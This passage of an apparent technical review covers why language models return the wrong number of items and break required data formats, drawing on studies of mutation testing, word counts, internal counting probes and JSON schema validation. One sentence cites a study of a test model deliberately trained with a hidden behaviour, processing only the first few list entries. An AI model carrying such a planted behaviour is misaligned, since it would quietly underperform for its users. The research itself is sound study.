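All four models date from 2024. With LLMut, larger Qwen models had higher rates, but GPT-4o had a lower rate than the smallest Qwen model. However, GPT-4o returned every Stateflow mutant that Valle and colleagues requested in batches of 25. The rate depends on the task, the prompt and the parser as well as the model.

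SMART makes three changes. It first splits each method into chunks at natural boundaries such as loops and "if" statements. The model still receives the whole method but may change only one chunk at a time, and the number of mutants requested is the number of lines in that chunk. With an average of 4.6 chunks per method, a request for about 33 mutants becomes several requests for roughly five each. SMART then searches 130,000 past bug fixes for the ones most similar to the chunk and uses them as examples. Finally, it fine-tunes the model, or trains it further for this specific task, on 13,760 mutants that resembled real bugs, in the required JSON format. Wang and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so its improvement comes from the first two changes. Across all their measures, chunking helped most, and retrieved examples added little once chunking was in place.

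A higher rate does not always mean more mutants, because chunking reduced the total requested by almost a quarter. Qwen2.5-32B delivered slightly fewer mutants with SMART than without it, although the number that compiled rose from about 18,600 to 19,200. GPT-4o, by contrast, delivered 2.7 times as many with SMART.

The generation rate also depends on whether a model's responses can be parsed, not only on how many mutants it writes. A model could score 50% by writing half the requested mutants in valid JSON, or by writing all of them but making half its responses unreadable. Fine-tuning on correctly formatted answers could therefore raise the rate without improving the count. Chunking could too, because a missing bracket may then make five mutants unreadable instead of 33.

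Wang and colleagues report average rates of 42.89% for LLMut and 65.6% for SMART in their summary. These averages match their results table only if each rate is weighted by the number of mutants delivered, which favours the models that delivered the most. Dividing the total number of parsed mutants by the total requested across both collections gives 24.9% for LLMut and 63.6% for SMART. Wang and colleagues also state in the text that LLMut is below 30% on ConDefects, but their table lists 59.68% for Qwen2.5-14B and 75.86% for Qwen2.5-32B.

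A shortfall in the count can also distort measures of quality. With SMART, GPT-4o's mutants detected 89.44% of the real bugs in Defects4J, up from 29.91%, but a tool that delivers more mutants has more chances to match a bug. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* controls for this by comparing the tools on random samples of 11,397 mutants from each, drawn ten times.

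### Exact word counts

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model produces the exact number requested. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with WISE, a set of 100 short tasks that require answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They collected three answers per task and wording from each of thirteen models, accessed in June 2026. The comparison below covers the nine models whose settings they could keep the same as in the original run. The last three columns are for individual models.

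| Instruction | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% | 80.7% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% | 35.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% | 83.0% | 44.7% | 42.0% |

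Moving the number to the end of the sentence cut average compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. Compliance fell by 45 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so a wording that works for one model may not work for another.

Most misses were small. With the first wording, the average absolute error was 0.71 words across eleven models. Zhan and colleagues left two Gemini models out of this average because their saved answers stayed at about three words whatever the target. When the instruction allowed anything from 8 to 12 words, the six models in that comparison complied 89.4% of the time.

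Most of these results come from models running without extended reasoning. Zhan and colleagues set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to none, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini have no reasoning mode. They don't specify a reasoning setting for the other models, but they capped every output at 120 tokens, which leaves little room to draft an answer and count its words. WISE therefore shows little about what the newer models can do when they have time to check their answers.

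Word counts are also an imperfect guide to counts of artefacts. Zhan and colleagues' program splits text at spaces, so it counts "fail-safe" as one word and a free-standing formatting mark as a word too. A model cannot number the words in its answer without adding more words, but it can keep count of test cases by labelling them from 1 to 20. However, a test case may run to hundreds of tokens, so a set of 20 raises problems of length that an eight-word answer does not. WISE is good evidence that compliance depends on phrasing, but it cannot be used to predict how often a model will return exactly 20 test cases.

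### Long outputs

Length becomes a problem of its own when each item is long. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words in English, or the same number of characters in Chinese. For each output they calculated the deviation *d*, which is the signed error divided by the target. Since positive and negative deviations cancel in an average, they converted each one into a score:

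score = 100 × *e*^(5*d*) if the text is too short, and 100 × *e*^(−2*d*) if it is too long

A text of the requested length scores 100. A text that is 10% too short scores 61 and one that is 10% too long scores 82, because the researchers considered surplus text easier to fix. When the instruction specified an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4. Scores were much higher when the instruction set only an upper limit, with 19 models above 90.

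Models had the most trouble producing exact lengths when the text was long. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40, which corresponds to a text about 18% too short. Some responses stopped early or refused the task, and at 8,192 words these averaged more than 10% of outputs. If a test case takes 80 words, a set of 50 takes 4,000, so a model with this weakness might produce too few items because the whole response is too long. This is an inference, since the tests measured prose rather than engineering artefacts and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

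Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for exact lengths from 55.4 to 61.3 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude draft a text, count the words and revise in its written reasoning, which helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones. They also asked models to add their own word counts, which were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat's stated count matched the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length. A program should therefore do the counting, even when the response includes its own total.

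A more recent study, *Length Value Model* (2026), adapts this benchmark to count tokens instead of words. Its results are not directly comparable with the original scores, so they cannot show whether models have improved.

### Small batches of test cases

Reasoning models have done well when asked for a few test cases. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to write tests in Alloy, a language for specifying the structure of a system. They requested three examples that satisfy and three that violate each of 43 requirements, or 258 tests in all.

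| Examples in the prompt | Correct syntax | Valid tests | Share of the 258 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 255 | 247 | 96% |
| One | 226 | 205 | 79% |
| None | 137 | 118 | 46% |

The last column is the usable yield, the share of requested items that arrive and pass every required check. Most of the drop came from bad syntax. With five examples, the count appears to have been correct. Cunha and Macedo ran that prompt three times, requesting 774 tests in total, and examined all 30 that were not valid. Each had an error in its syntax or content, so none was missing. Claude Opus 4.1 also returned all 258 tests in readable form, though fewer were valid.

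Six tests per request is a small number, and a prompt can make the count even easier to meet. Isaku and colleagues wanted three tests per medical rule and gave each test its own named field in the JSON, so the model only had to fill in the fields. Neither result shows how reliably a reasoning model would produce 25 or 50 items in one response.

Cunha and Macedo varied the number of tests requested between 2 and 10. GPT-5 produced a complete set of valid tests for 41 of the 43 requirements when asked for two, and for 34 to 36 when asked for four or more, with no steady decline beyond four. Larger sets were also better at detecting incorrect specifications written by students. The average share they missed fell from 38.1% with two tests to 6.4% with ten, which would not have happened if the additional tests had been near-duplicates.

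## Why language models lose count

Studies of counting in language models cover three tasks: counting the items in a list in the prompt, keeping count of items while writing them, and deciding when to stop. Most experiments test the first, but a model asked for 34 mutants has to do the other two.

### What each task requires

A language model has no variable that it sets to zero and raises by one for each item. Each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model recalculates layer by layer. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one token draw on those at earlier tokens. The final activation at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

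To count a list in the prompt, a language model must add up a small contribution from every item and convert the total into a number, often in a single step. When the model writes a list, it also processes the items it has already written, so it can compare their number with the target as it goes.

A language model can end a response by choosing a token, just as it chooses every other token. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes an end-of-sequence token that completes the response, and a maximum length for the whole sequence. A JSON array ends earlier, when the model follows a mutant with a closing bracket instead of a comma and another mutant. If the bracket had a 5% chance after each of the first 33 mutants, only 18% of responses would reach 34 (0.95³³). A list can therefore end early even if the model has not miscounted.

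The first task is hard partly because standard attention computes a weighted average, and an average hides how many things went into it. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analysed this mathematically for a single attention layer. In the simplest case, a list of *n* items lands on a line at the point

*n* / (*n* + *w*)

where *w* is the weight of an end marker relative to one item. With *w* = 100, going from one item to two moves the point by 0.0097, but going from 100 to 101 moves it by only 0.0025. Neighbouring counts crowd together as the list grows. A larger *w* evens out the steps but also shrinks them, so a later stage must magnify smaller differences. Real models have dozens of layers, so the formula describes a difficulty they face and not a limit on how far they can count.

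### A count that does not reach the answer

Two studies from May 2026 argue that small models often represent the right count internally but fail to state it. Both use probes. To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations for lists of known length, fit a simple formula that predicts the length from those activations, and test it on other lists. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the length, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change an activation partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes.

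Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked models how many animals of one kind appeared in a passage that also mentioned others. In Qwen3-8B, a probe's predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true count, yet only 7.2% of the model's freely written answers were correct. With other prompt formats and answer lengths, the share of correct answers ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%.

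Garcia then compared the direction in which activations move as the count rises with the directions the output stage uses to select digits. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was at most 0.032, about what random directions would give. Retraining only the part of the output stage that selects the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could answer only with a digit, but produced no correct answers in free generation. With a small addition to the attention layers, trained on counting tasks, the model reached 83.1% accuracy in free generation. Whatever blocks the count therefore isn't confined to the output stage. This second gain is weaker evidence that the model already had the count but couldn't output it, because training on counting can also teach a model a better way to count.

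*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five models on a list of ten copies of the word "apple". Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B counted correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes could still recover the true count from the models that got it wrong.

Venkatesh traced the wrong answer in Llama-3.2-1B to one processing block in layer 14 of 16. The block changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8, although the correct answer, 10, stayed among the top five. Switching the block off never corrected a wrong answer. For 12 or 15 apples, it changed the answer from 8 to 16. A similar intervention worked better in Llama-3.2-3B, where replacing a late block's output with its average on lists of different words brought all six answers for lists of 8 to 15 apples within one of the correct count.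 Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten apples also corrected that model's answer, but not Llama-3.2-1B's.

These probes could be detecting the length of the prompt instead of the count, because every extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer. This is less likely for Garcia's passages, whose length varied independently of the count.

### Different models make different mistakes

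If all models lose count for the same reason, their errors should look alike. In September 2026, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested this by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items (*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*). These are the results for four of them.

| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number for an odd one |
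| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number for an odd one |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |

In one comparison of seven models, Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the popular explanation that models miscount because words are split into several tokens. Other problems with the input remain possible, since random strings are also easier to tell apart.

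Evidence from inside the models agrees with the May studies. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Probes were worse at recovering the wrong number the model was about to write.

But engineers cannot assume that a correction for one model will work in another that makes the same error. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late block, which corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen2.5-32B, the change made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84.

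### A limit specific to each model

Language models tend to lose count abruptly as lists get longer. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count increasingly long sequences of identical items. They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, while Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to a tenth of the capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50.

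How far a model can count depends on the text as well as the model. One model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Single measurements of the same model can also differ by 20% to 30%, so a small difference between models is weak evidence that one counts better than another.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. This is probably because the items were identical, so even if a model writes "30 so far", nothing in the sequence marks where the thirtieth item was.

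Dai and Fan's probes of six open-weight models show that the May studies' explanation, that a model contains the right count but doesn't state it, fits short lists but not longer ones. Within a model's capacity, a probe on the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Beyond it, no probe could read the exact count from any layer, although the early layers still carried a rough signal of size. In the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose. They also tested sequences that mixed the target with other items, and could read the count separately from the total length. This makes it less likely that such probes measure only the length of the prompt.

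### Keeping track while writing

Fewer studies examine what happens as a model writes. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to write sentences with a set number of words and a particular last word. For targets below 11 words, nearly all the sentences were exactly the right length. At a target of 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

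Researchers found that a language model with no explicit counter had learned an approximate countdown to a target sentence length. The combined output of three attention heads, units that each carry out one attention calculation, grew as the sentence approached that length. To test whether the model used the stored target, the researchers replaced the activations that held it with those from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence. The model then strongly favoured the final word at the shorter length.

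The same heads also responded to lengths that were not stated in the prompt. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at the same point. Dunefsky and colleagues did not test lists of items, but a similar effect could occur there. If a prompt's worked example contains five mutants, the model might generate a number closer to five, even if the instruction specifies 34.

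Models are also limited in how many items they can write out accurately. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical items, which doesn't require working out a total. Both copied sequences of up to a few hundred items exactly, but made errors on longer ones. This limit is higher than the same models' limit for counting, and far above the number of test cases in a typical request.

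A model's activations also carry information about when the response will end. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the length of a response before its first token. On school mathematics problems, the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the average response from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The researchers did not try random directions for comparison, and the result does not show that the model normally uses this estimate. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that scaling certain internal units changed the length of outputs without making the text less informative. Length can apparently vary somewhat independently of content, so a response could come out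 short for reasons unrelated to the count.

### Why written numbers help

A model can avoid much of the internal bookkeeping by writing the count down. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to put a descending number before every word and to stop at zero. A five-word sentence would look like this:

> (5) The (4) door (3) must (2) reopen (1) immediately (0)

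A program then removes the numbers. Each new number depends only on the one before it, which helps the model keep track, and zero marks the end, which helps it stop. Xie and Lee tested the method on requests for 1 to 1,000 English words.

| Model | Exact length: ordinary prompt | Exact length: countdown | Average error: ordinary prompt | Average error: countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 129 words | 2 words |
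| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 618 words | 8 words |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1,101 words | 50 words |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% | 486 words | 26 words |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% | 34 words | 347 words |

The reasoning model o4-mini hit the exact length more often with the countdown, but its average error grew tenfold because it sometimes refused the task or stopped after the first few numbers. The countdown can also lower quality. On varied chat tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's exact-length rate from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered its average quality score from 4.84 to 4.06. (The paper's abstract gives a rate above 95% for these tasks, but its results table does not support that figure.) When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft and then a numbered version in the same response, the rate was 66.9% and the score rose to 5.33. Numbering every word also doubles much of the output. Labelling whole test cases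 would avoid this.

Writing out steps also helps a model count items in a text, provided it can tell them apart. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 records about different cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning across 12 comparisons fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for 20. With reasoning, the models listed the records one by one before giving a total, and accuracy across all tests rose by 28 to 63 percentage points.

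Shan and colleagues found that attention moved from one record to the next as the list grew. They then inserted the activations recorded after a later item one step earlier in another list. Qwen3-8B skipped ahead to the matching next record in 24 of 30 trials, and never did so in the control trials. The activations evidently encoded the model's place in the list, even though the items were not numbered. The model relied on the list it had written to produce its final answer. Erasing its activations for the original records left accuracy at 97%, but erasing those for its own list cut accuracy to 1%.

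Listing the items reduces counting errors but doesn't eliminate them, because the model can miss an item at any step. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting all *N* items right is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a 1% failure rate per step, the chance of counting 34 items correctly is 71%.

### Why a list might stop at five

Losing count is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's results in the Java study described earlier, where it averaged roughly five parseable mutants when about 34 were requested. It could plausibly explain a smaller error, such as returning 24 mutants instead of 25. But five is far below the median capacity of 50, and GPT-4o fell about 85% short, whereas the sentences in Dunefsky and colleagues' experiment missed their targets by only a few words. Few models lose count by five, yet GPT-4o still ended up with only half the number requested when the Java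 task was split into requests for about five mutants each.

Other causes should leave different traces in the output, which an engineer can look for in saved responses.

| Possible cause | What to expect |
|---|---|
| The model loses count | Lists close to the requested number, some of them too long |
| The output reaches a limit | Text that breaks off in the middle of an item |
| Training favoured short answers | Complete, properly closed lists that are much too short |
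| The model runs out of distinct ideas | Repeated or strained items towards the end |

Output limits cut off some responses. If a mutant takes 60 tokens, a limit of 1,024 tokens ends the response during the eighteenth, and the missing closing bracket may make the first 17 unreadable too. Merzouk and colleagues used that limit. Llama-3.1-8B reached it in 31% of its test responses to a set of long reasoning problems but in fewer than 1% of those to school mathematics. But limits don't explain every wrong length. Xie and Lee allowed 32,768 tokens, and no target exceeded 1,000 words, yet GPT-4.1 missed its target by 129 words on average under the ordinary prompt.

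The evidence that training towards shorter answers makes models lose count is mostly indirect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test model deliberately trained to process only the first few entries in lists of 8 to 14 items. This shows that training can produce early stopping, but doesn't show that ordinary training does. Ait Hou and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 from different training stages and found that when the models were wrong, the base model favoured small numbers and later versions favoured mid-sized ones. Training can therefore change how a model miscounts, but this experiment measured the numbers models stated, not the length of the lists they wrote. A direct test would give the same request for 34 mutants to versions of one model from before and after each training stage.

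A model that runs out of distinct ideas seems more likely to pad its list than to cut it short. Barali and Paudel observed such padding, although its extent varied widely between models. In a pilot, stating a minimum raised the share of overlong lists by 13 percentage points for Ministral 3 14B and by 60 for Gemma 4 31B. The Stateflow results also suggest this, since many mutants were duplicates but few were missing. When GPT-4o stopped at five mutants for a 34-line Java method, it had not exhausted the possibilities, because such a method allows far more than 34 one-line changes.

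## Output that breaks a required data format

A receiving program can reject a model's entire output for breaking the required format, even if the output contains exactly the right number of items. Many generation pipelines carry artefacts as JSON, as Valle and colleagues did with their Stateflow charts. JSON Schema is the de facto standard for writing schemas for this data, according to *AI-assisted JSON Schema Creation and Mapping* (2025).

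### Five kinds of format failure

Suppose the door controller's schema requires every transition to have a "from" and a "to", both text, and a "delay", which is a whole number of seconds from 0 to 60. A correct transition would be `{"from": "Open", "to": "Closing", "delay": 5}`.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Text around the data | `Here it is: {"from": "Open", "to": "Closing", "delay": 5}` |
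| Broken syntax | `{"from": "Open", "to": "Closing", "delay": 5` |
| Missing field | `{"from": "Open", "to": "Closing"}` |
| Wrong type | `{"from": "Open", "to": "Closing", "delay": "five"}` |
| Broken limit | `{"from": "Open", "to": "Closing", "delay": 500}` |

A strict parser rejects the first two, and a validator that applies the schema rejects the other three. A limit can be a range of numbers, a maximum length, a pattern that text must match or a list of permitted values.

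Whether a value counts as the wrong type depends partly on the validator's settings. Pydantic is a Python library that engineers often use to check model output. By default, it accepts the text "true" in a true-or-false field, but strict mode rejects it, according to Pydantic's *Validation Errors*.

Text around the data is often a Markdown fence, a line of three backticks before and after a block of code. Chat programs use fences to display code, but a JSON parser cannot read them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 for Markdown documents. The models put a fence around the whole reply 36.9% of the time when the prompt did not mention fences, and 19.0% of the time when it forbade them. *Less Is More* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small model running on a phone. Most of the model's early replies had fences around the JSON, and 20–30% still did after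 the developers banned them in the prompt.

Broken syntax is rarer. In a separate test by Lee and Kang, all the JSON parsed, even with brackets nested five or more levels deep. The same models often failed with Markdown fences and Python's triple quotation marks. These use the same marker to open and close a block, so a marker inside the text can close the block early. JSON avoids this problem because its opening and closing brackets differ.

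### Valid data with wrong values

Data in the right format can still be wrong. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and checked every value in the answers against a reference. The main test, published in April 2026, has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia. In one, the question is whether two film directors have the same nationality, and the schema requires their names and nationalities, a yes-or-no answer and the reasoning behind it.

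Parse failures were below 2% for 19 of the 21 models, and six models had none. The main exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose JSON failed to parse in 13.2% of cases. The median model's output matched the schema 97.5% of the time, but 17–31% of values were wrong, depending on the model. The results for five of the models follow, with complex schemas weighted more heavily.

| Model | Meets the schema | Values correct | Whole answer correct |
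|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the 17–31% range to models with more than 97% compliance, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which did not exceed 97%. The range for the 16 models that did is 17–25%. The scoring also gives zero for every value in an answer that breaks the schema, so GPT-OSS-20B's format failures also lower its value score. Dividing that score by its compliance rate suggests that about 81% of the values in its schema-compliant answers were correct, close to GPT-5.4's 83%.

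Even 17% probably overstates the share of errors that would matter to an engineer. A value counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" is wrong where the reference has "American", and the right items in a different order are also wrong. Even the free-text reasoning in the directors example has to match word for word under the published formula. Other errors would matter in any setting, such as when one model changed a product's target age from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which checking against a schema would not catch. In a smaller test with three models, constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema, changed value accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

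Newer models show a similar gap on engineering artefacts, although the best have nearly closed it. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on describing air-conditioning systems in YAML, another text format for structured data. A program turned each description into a simulation and compared the simulation's behaviour with a reference.

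Limits on permitted values caught some errors. A temperature of 16 °C written as 16 K parses but falls outside the permitted range of 200 to 500 K. A component of the wrong size can pass all such checks. With up to three rounds of correction, seven of the eight models produced a description the program could build in at least 98.6% of trials. The share of trials in which the description also behaved correctly ranged from 50.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 98.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's figure may understate its ability, because 30 of its 35 failed trials included an attempt that hit the output limit.

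### Nine models and the rules they broke

A compliance rate does not show which rules a model breaks. To find out, Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on questions about general knowledge and company finances. The models worked in three steps:

1. List the people, places and other entities in the question, with an identifier for each.
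2. Collect facts about them.
3. Write an answer and list the identifiers that support it.

Each step had its own Pydantic schema. The prompt contained that schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without Markdown fences. If the output failed validation, the program sent back the error message and allowed up to three more attempts.

Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, or 28.2%. Verma gave each failure one label.

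| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence around the output | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier does not match its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unreadable output | 1 | 0.1% |

None of these labels refers to a misplaced bracket or comma. The one unreadable output was an empty reply, apparently because the model had used up its 4,096-token limit. No wrong types occurred.

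Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the overall rate drops to 9.3%.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Pattern | 66.7% |
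| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Pattern | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Length | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Pattern | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but for different reasons, so a fix for one may not help another. A newer model can also have a problem that its predecessor did not. Sonnet 4.6 never used a fence in 502 attempts, while fences caused most of Sonnet 5's failures. The last four models in the table had only 9 to 14 failures each, so their shares are rough estimates.

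### What a fence can hide

Pydantic can report several errors at once. In an example from its documentation, a single object produces five, including a missing field, a wrong type and a value outside its limit. But the text has to parse first, so if there is a code fence around the JSON, Pydantic reports only that the text is not valid JSON.

Verma removed the code fences from all 681 fenced outputs and validated them again, but only 327 (48.0%) passed. Of the 354 that failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had an identifier that did not match its pattern, and one lacked a field. Once the fences were removed, 90.2% of Sonnet 5's fenced outputs passed, compared with only 45.3% of Haiku 4.5's.

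These hidden errors used up Haiku 4.5's chances to correct its output. All 475 of its first attempts had fences, despite the instruction. After the first error message, 240 of the second attempts passed and 165 still had fences. From the third attempt on, none had fences, and every one that failed broke a length limit.

The model ran out of attempts 24 times. Each time, the same field had been too long from the start, but the error messages mentioned only invalid JSON while the code fence was there. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model had only one attempt left when a message first mentioned the length limit. A program could avoid this by checking the JSON inside the fence before it writes the error message. Verma recommends this but did not test whether it leads to more successful corrections.

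Hidden errors can also make a prompt change look harmful. Verma gave Haiku 4.5 a prompt with two example replies, one correctly formatted and one with a code fence.

| Share of Haiku 4.5's attempts | Original prompt | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fence around the output | 49.0% | 25.0% |
| Length limit broken, no fence | 14.4% | 22.7% |
| Length limit broken, with or without a fence | 37.8% | 36.9% |

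The first two rows suggest that the new prompt reduced fences. Overlong text was about as common as before, as the third row shows, and seems to increase in the first two rows only because it had become visible. The two sets of attempts covered different mixes of questions, so the comparison is weak evidence that the examples themselves reduced the fences.

Some checks ran only after all the individual fields had passed. Two of them required the model to state how many entities or facts it had listed. No attempt that reached these checks gave the wrong number, although the lists could have at most eight items.

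### When the rule is at fault

A rejection is clearly the model's failure if the prompt states the rule and the rule leaves an obvious right answer. The rejections caused by Haiku 4.5's code fences meet both conditions. It is harder to tell whether the model is at fault for other rejections in the same study.

Each entity's identifier had to match this pattern:

`^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$`

An identifier must start with a lower-case letter, followed by 2 to 30 characters that are each a lower-case letter, a digit or an underscore. A GPT-5.6 model gave the identifier 888_7th_avenue to an entity whose name was a street address. The identifier is faithful to the name, but the pattern rejects it because it starts with a digit.

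The model's identifier, 888_7th_avenue, breaks the pattern stated in the prompt, but it fits the prompt's written description, "lowercase snake_case" (lower-case words joined by underscores). The pattern would accept building_888_7th_avenue, as Verma points out, but also avenue_888_7th, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer either. If the engineer needs a building to have the same identifier every time, the specification needs a rule for names that start with a digit.

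The engineer could instead let identifiers start with a digit. When Verma tried this with two GPT-5.6 models (the new pattern also allowed capitals and hyphens), rejections for a leading digit fell from four to zero. Some identifiers were still rejected for being too long, four under the old pattern and ten under the new one. Because the 31-character limit is part of the pattern, Pydantic reports both problems as a pattern mismatch, and an engineer who reads only the error type might fix the wrong one.

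The program checked the supporting identifiers in the third step against the same pattern, but the prompt did not state this rule and the schema described the identifiers only as text. Four attempts failed the check. The missing rule does not fully explain these failures, because the prompt for that step listed identifiers that had already passed the pattern and asked the model to use them, so exact copies would have passed. Three of the four failures also came from a single run of GPT-4o mini, which repeated the mistake twice after an error message had given it the pattern.

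Some length limits may be stricter than the receiving program needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded length limits 18 times, mostly by a little. Eight of its notes, for example, had 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same saved outputs against higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. Raising the limit makes sense if someone chose 250 as a convenient round number, but the longer notes are unusable if a database field holds only 250 characters.

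Ambiguous instructions can also lead to a broken format. The phone model in *Less Is More* translated the field name "hints" into Portuguese as "dicas", apparently because it applied the output-language instruction to field names too. A validator would report a missing field, but the prompt had not made clear that field names should stay in English.

Engineers can easily overlook a missing rule, because models often follow it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, the output met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For format requirements, this was true in 70.7% of cases. However, large drops in compliance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Stating every requirement can also reduce compliance,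 which fell by up to 19% as the researchers added more requirements to the prompt.

### Models that return the schema

GPT-4o's most common failure was schema echo, which means returning the schema itself. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) studied schema echo in small models that extract data from US government forms. They traced it to reusable definitions, which let a schema describe an object once and refer to it elsewhere. The schema below, for part of the door controller, defines a transition this way.

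```json
{
  "$defs": {
    "Transition": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "from": {"type": "string"},
        "to": {"type": "string"}
      }
    }
  },
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "start": {"type": "string"},
    "first_move": {"$ref": "#/$defs/Transition"}
  }
}
```

The correct output contains only the data:

`{"start": "Closed", "first_move": {"from": "Closed", "to": "Opening"}}`

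Barzelay and colleagues found two forms of schema echo. Some models, such as InternVL3.5 1B, copied the definitions and returned no data:

`{"start": {"type": "string"}, ...}`

Others, such as Qwen3-VL 2B, extracted the right data but wrapped it in parts of the schema:

`{"type": "object", "properties": {"start": "Closed", ...}}`

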